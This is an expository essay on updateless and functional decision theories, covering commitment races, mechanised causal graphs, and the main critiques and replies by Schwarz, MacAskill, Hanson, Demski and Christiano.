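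Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. Logical updatelessness can therefore both help and hurt an agent, because the early choice that wins the million in the agent simulates predictor problem is also an early move in a commitment race. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once, and an agent that hopes to influence others has a reason to do it as soon as possible.

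If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo gives an example of such a crash in which two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully.

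For example, suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and the second can't use more than $60. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $62.50 and the second $37.50, which is 62.5% of the most each could get. If each agent has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands total $112.50 and can't both be met, even though neither is outrageous.

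Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early also pushes agents to commit before they have thought of a better commitment. This answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the problem and commit to something more flexible. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) adds that updateless agents have to decide in advance when to let their policy depend on what they learn about others. They make that decision using their prior beliefs, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash, and no rule prevents this for all priors.

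*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI could solve commitment races, though it accepts that whoever commits before observing the other side seems to gain too much. Another proposal is to delay when commitments become binding, so that agents can first see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. The delay could start a new race over who confirms or withdraws first.

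Economists have also studied commitment in ordinary bargaining, where it need not be so destructive. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who bargain repeatedly and can give up some of their payoff to commit to demanding a certain share. Both get nothing in any period when their commitments are incompatible, and past agreements become the starting point for later talks. If the players are patient enough and give up little to commit, then in some equilibria they lose almost nothing to conflict. This is encouraging for agents that meet many times and expect to play the same equilibrium, but less so for agents that fixed their policies before they knew of each other.

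Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that don't require the players to settle who should get more. The players commit to replacing their game with one that has the same strategic structure but gives both better payoffs. They can expect to play the new game as they would have played the old one, so both can accept the change even if they disagree about how the old game would have ended. The paper extends earlier versions of this idea to players who can destroy some of their own payoff, transfer it to each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In its experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones. The players can still end up in conflict, but they lose less from it. They also have to agree to the replacement before either is bound by an incompatible commitment.

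## Are these theories rivals of causal and evidential decision theory?

Timeless, updateless and ambient decision theory give a new account of what an agent chooses, but a causal or evidential decision theorist might accept that account and keep her old decision rule. Yudkowsky introduced TDT as an extension of causal networks, and a TDT agent calculates much as a CDT agent would if she could intervene on the output of a computation. UDT looks more like EDT, because Dai hoped to define "supposing that S returns Y" by conditioning on a logical fact. ADT is harder to classify because its agent proves implications instead of intervening or conditioning. If the new theories change only what is chosen, the dispute between intervening and conditioning should arise within them too.

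### Two axes and six theories

It does carry on, according to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*, which says what she does for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the main arrows are:

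```
decision rule             → act, mechanism of prediction
mechanism of prediction   → prediction
act, prediction           → winnings
```

An agent following evidential decision theory conditions on her act, which is evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction. Causal decision theory cuts the causal arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. An agent who sets the rule itself changes both the act and the prediction.

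The theories then differ along two axes. An agent can condition, intervene in a graph of physical causes, or intervene in a graph that also contains logical dependence. She can also be *updateful*, evaluating acts in the light of what she has observed, or *updateless*, evaluating whole rules without conditioning on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues try the six combinations on Newcomb's problem, on a version with transparent boxes, and on a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code:

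| Theory | What the agent does with the graph | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act, conditions on observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
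| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

If the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem simply forecast the agent's act, she could make every forecast wrong by resolving to take both boxes if she saw the million and only the large box if she didn't. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the predictor fill the large box if it expects her to take only that box *on seeing it full*.

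Updateless CDT takes one box in both box problems without any logical nodes, because the graph makes the agent's rule a physical cause of the prediction, except when the predictor reads DNA. It differs from FDT only in the twin problem. Setting the agent's rule can mean changing what the agent's own machine does with its source code, which doesn't affect the twin, or changing what that code does wherever it runs.

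MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier updateful version of FDT, although TDT seems to fit the description closely. They class UDT with FDT, although Dai intended UDT to be evidential, because both seem meant to capture the same notion of dependence. Neither theory has a formal definition that would settle whether they do. An earlier scheme by Scott Garrabrant, found in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, has a third axis for whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical thing or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues fold this axis into the choice of graph because it makes no difference to an evidentialist, for whom evidence about what she will do is also evidence about what agents like her will do.

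The updateless EDT row is awkward for the newer theories because it matches FDT's in all three problems. Updateless EDT requires only statistics about how agents with various rules have fared, whereas FDT requires the effects of logical interventions, which nobody knows how to discover, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. But if an agent can work out her own rule, the other rules have probability zero for her, and conditioning on one of them means dividing by zero. Updateless EDT therefore doesn't remove the need for logical counterfactuals in every case.

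### What counts as the same program?

Most published criticism concerns functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in an academic philosophy journal. Abram Demski has described FDT as an umbrella term that is partly vague by design. Because FDT agents are updateless, most of the objections also apply to UDT.

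Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal, which rejected it, and explained his doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One doubt concerns supposing that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept that whatever follows from a false supposition would be true if the supposition were. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square, since anything follows from a contradiction. The agent's probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute.

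These are the difficulties behind spurious proofs, described in a philosopher's terms. Schwarz wonders why the agent can't instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses this act*, an ordinary proposition that might be true. This supposition would bring her close to the updateless theories without logical graphs, and an agent using an evidential version could still cooperate with a twin.

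In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill raises another objection to the notion of dependence by pointing out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Most ways of predicting people resemble this one, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

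Demski is willing to accept that result. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot, a Scot who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, and she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. The prediction might still depend weakly on her choice. Suppose one Scot in ten, including her, read the same fairy tale as a child, and it shaped how they all choose. If she had chosen differently, the others would have too, but a 10% shift might not change the predictor's opinion of Scots. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is true for many people, but then their intuition supports EDT rather than FDT.

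MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation must change abruptly at some point between similar cases. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in it. FDT recommends taking two boxes. If the mechanism is gradually replaced by someone who examines the lesion, works out what you will do and puts in money accordingly, then at some tiny change FDT starts recommending one box. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, since a slight change in value can reverse a choice between two nearly equal options. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the expected values then change smoothly and only the choice changes abruptly, but it doesn't explain what the degrees measure.

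#### Two calculators and a stranger

The deepest of these objections is that the physical facts about a brain or machine don't determine which program it is running. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country too, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact makes one description the correct one. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm would then depend on how someone interpreted its symbols, and so would what FDT recommends.

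A defender can reply that only logical dependence matters, not whether two programs are identical. Dai's account of logical consequences already covered programs that merely use part of S's output. Suppose a predictor's machine lights a lamp if its simulation of you takes one box and leaves it dark if the simulation takes two, and a clerk fills Box B only when the lamp is lit. Someone could read the lit lamp as "two boxes" and conclude that the machine computes the opposite of your decision. The lamp would still depend on your program's output in the same way, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 under both readings. The minus signs make no difference for the same reason.

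The economist Robin Hanson had raised a harder version of this problem ten years earlier in *What Program Are You?* (2009). He argued that one can divide any physical object into a program and its data in a vast number of ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, on different data. At the other, the object's whole state is its program and there is no data. TDT refers to "this computation" as if there were one correct division.

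Here the choice can change the verdict. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with the usual payoffs (2 each if you both cooperate, 1 each if you both defect). Your brains each contain a *summariser*, which turns memories into a description of the situation, and a *chooser*, which turns that description into a move. Your choosers are identical and have received the same description today, but your memories differ.

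- If your program is the chooser, you and the stranger run the same program on the same input. Both moves change together, so you compare 2 with 1 and cooperate.
- If your program is the summariser and chooser together, the inputs are your different memories. The two computations are then distinct. If you hold the stranger's move fixed, defecting pays 1 more.

Dependence helps less in this case. Even if the larger programs are related because they share a chooser, supposing that your whole program returns "cooperate" doesn't settle which part of it behaved differently. If the chooser did, the stranger cooperates too, but if your summariser produced a different description from your memories, the stranger's move stays the same. The physical facts about the two brains don't determine where to make the imaginary change, so someone has to decide.

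An AI that knows its source code, as Dai assumed, at least starts with a definite program. But it still has to find that program in a world of particles, so knowing the source code doesn't settle the question.

Counting too many physical systems as running FDT's algorithm is as much of a problem as counting too few. Many accounts of computation allow any mapping from physical states to computational ones, and MacAskill notes that some part of the US economy might then happen to match the algorithm. An agent who imagined a different output would have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering, about which physical systems have minds, suggests a possible way to do so. It weighs interpretations by criteria such as simplicity and whether they would still hold if circumstances had been different. The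 mapping between the economy and FDT's algorithm would probably do badly on both.

In the game against the stranger, suppose you give weight *w* to interpretations on which your move and the stranger's change together, and the rest to those on which the stranger's move is fixed. Cooperating gains you 1 if the moves change together and loses you 1 if the stranger's move is fixed, so you should cooperate if *w* is above one half. But people who weigh simplicity differently can get different answers from the same physics.

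Demski thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering. Yudkowsky, replying to Hanson, more modestly called TDT a "solution-fragment" and said that if he had the complete decision process, he would already be coding it as an AI. The indeterminacy seems to me a real obstacle to applying the theory to brains, though a narrower one than MacAskill's calculator example suggests.

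### Acts that are plainly worse for the person choosing

Even when the dependence is perfectly clear, FDT can recommend an act that the agent knows will hurt her. In one of Schwarz's examples, you can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and prefers to threaten those people. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you have already been threatened and refusing can't change that.

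A commenter objected that FDT would often pay. Suppose ruin costs you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. Paying costs $1, and refusing costs an average of $100,000 × *e*, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could make mistakes that rarely. At an error rate of one in a million, refusers lose ten cents on average, but a refuser who is threatened loses $100,000 to avoid paying $1.

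In Schwarz's other, stranger case, you are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not existing has utility 0, a miserable life 10 and a good life 100, and *q* is the probability that your father's choice depended on the same output as yours, then having children has expected utility 10 and not having them has 100 × (1 − *q*). FDT therefore recommends having children if *q* is above 90%, while a CDT agent in your place stays childless and has a good life.

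One commenter thought the story impossible, because your father would have needed the same reason to have you, and so would his father, and so on forever. Schwarz replied that you need only have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice. Another commenter objected that the CDT agent faces an easier problem, since she owes her existence to a father whose decision procedure she doesn't share. She does benefit from other people's FDT, like the CDT program in Dai's submission game. But that only explains her good fortune, and the FDT agent is still miserable for the sake of an existence she already has.

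MacAskill turns this kind of case into an argument:

1. If you are certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings you the most. MacAskill calls this *Guaranteed Payoffs*.
2. FDT sometimes recommends a different option.
3. Therefore FDT is wrong.

The example for the second premise has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice will influence nobody else. FDT recommends taking Left.

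Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad for you as losing 10²⁶ dollars. An agent disposed to take Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent disposed to take Right almost always pays $100.

Whether FDT recommends Left depends on which situation the predictor simulated you in, which MacAskill did not specify. If she simulated you looking at an *empty* Left box, your response to a visible bomb had no effect on her prediction, and an FDT agent takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* specifies that the predictor considered what you would do on seeing the bomb.

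Demski accepts the recommendation and rejects the first premise. On this view, someone who sees the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Demski adds that a decision problem should include a procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do on average under that procedure. But you can still take the other box after seeing the bomb, whereas a gambler can't take back her stake after the dice have landed.

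Still, Guaranteed Payoffs is stronger than it looks, because it also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay once she has reached town. By then she knows what each option will bring, and keeping her money brings her more. Anyone who thinks it rational for her to pay must therefore reject the principle. MacAskill and Schwarz can consistently say that she should keep the money, but they then need another explanation for why it is good to be someone who pays.

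### Do agents who follow FDT do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more utility. They add that it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one you would hide from your children for their own good.

The transparent boxes show why their opponents are unmoved. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and compare an agent who always takes both boxes with one who leaves the $1,000 behind if she sees the million:

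| Test | Takes both | Leaves the $1,000 if she sees the million |
|---|---|---|
| Put each in front of a full box | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Put each in front of an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Send each to meet the predictor (average) | $11,000 | $990,010 |

Schwarz thinks the fairer test is to put both agents in the same situation, however it came about. The agent who takes both boxes then never does worse. Demski prefers to start both agents before the prediction, in which case the agent who takes one box easily does better. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues more generally that any comparison of decision theories relies on some counterfactual about the agent, and different counterfactuals favour different theories. Success alone can't settle the dispute, because each side measures it with a test that its own theory passes.

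The results also depend on the environment. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critique by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT. The usual reply is that one could invent such a government for any theory, so the only problems that should count are "fair" ones, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist won't find Newcomb's problem fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which she can't control.

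Under Demski's more exact standard, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill tried to refute this with an example. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that the standard would have you choose avocado, because it uses your old beliefs. But a policy can depend on what you learn. If you initially gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, always choosing it has a 70% chance of getting you your favourite, while choosing whichever you prefer after tasting both is certain to. The standard is coherent and handles ordinary learning correctly, but a critic can still ask why an agent who has seen the bomb should care about the standard.

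FDT agents have less reason than CDT agents to rewrite themselves, an advantage that doesn't depend on the choice of test. MacAskill doesn't think this refutes CDT. A standard for judging acts can be correct even if people do badly when they try to apply it directly. For example, someone who believes that right actions are those that maximise well-being may do more good by following simple rules, such as keeping promises, than by calculating the effects of each act.

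### Are they answering different questions?

MacAskill concludes that FDT and CDT are not rivals, because CDT is a criterion for which acts are rational, while the case for FDT is mostly about which procedure an agent should follow. His alternative, *global* CDT, applies the causal standard separately to acts, character and everything else. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person you are.

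In a 2019 interview, excerpted on LessWrong as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly says that the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic. He argues that causal decision theorists shouldn't recommend building CDT into an AI, because doing so would have bad effects. He thinks most of them would also agree that they should stop doing the "right" thing if they could. In his view, they and the updateless theorists disagree about how to use words like "right" and about which questions are interesting.

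The practical lesson Christiano draws is to consider the effects of other people having expected your decision, as well as the effects of the decision itself. If a friend tells you a secret, repeating it might do some good, but your friend wouldn't have told you if you were known to repeat secrets.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) goes further by treating the costly act as cooperation with one's past self, not as the rational choice. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing blackmail, if you can. So you could now make a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Research on updateless theories then becomes the study of what this commitment covers. It covers the bomb case, so someone who has made it takes Left. The post contrasts this with global CDT, which can't justify paying in a counterfactual mugging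 that uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, if the agent learned the fact before thinking about such offers.

This makes the advice easier to accept, but it doesn't satisfy everyone. A CDT agent commits herself only when the commitment has good effects. If someone predicted her choice last year, before she had thought about any of this, committing today can't change the prediction, and CDT gives her no reason to act as though it could. The post's answer is that hardly anyone has yet faced a predictor accurate enough for this to matter, which makes the disagreement less urgent for people but doesn't resolve it.

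Christiano also mentions a disagreement about facts. When he imagines standing at the cash machine as Parfit's hitchhiker, he takes seriously the possibility that he exists only in the driver's reasoning, and that his choice will determine whether the real hitchhiker gets a lift. Someone who thinks imagined people have no experiences will find that absurd, whatever she means by "right".

The dispute about what depends on a decision also arises when the question is which program to build. An engineer who builds two programs to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other should make them cooperate, even by CDT's standard, because her design causes both moves. But suppose two engineers who think alike each build one program, without any contact, and neither program can read the other's code. A CDT engineer treats the other program as fixed and builds one that defects. An FDT engineer reasons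 that her counterpart will probably reach the same conclusion, and builds one that cooperates.
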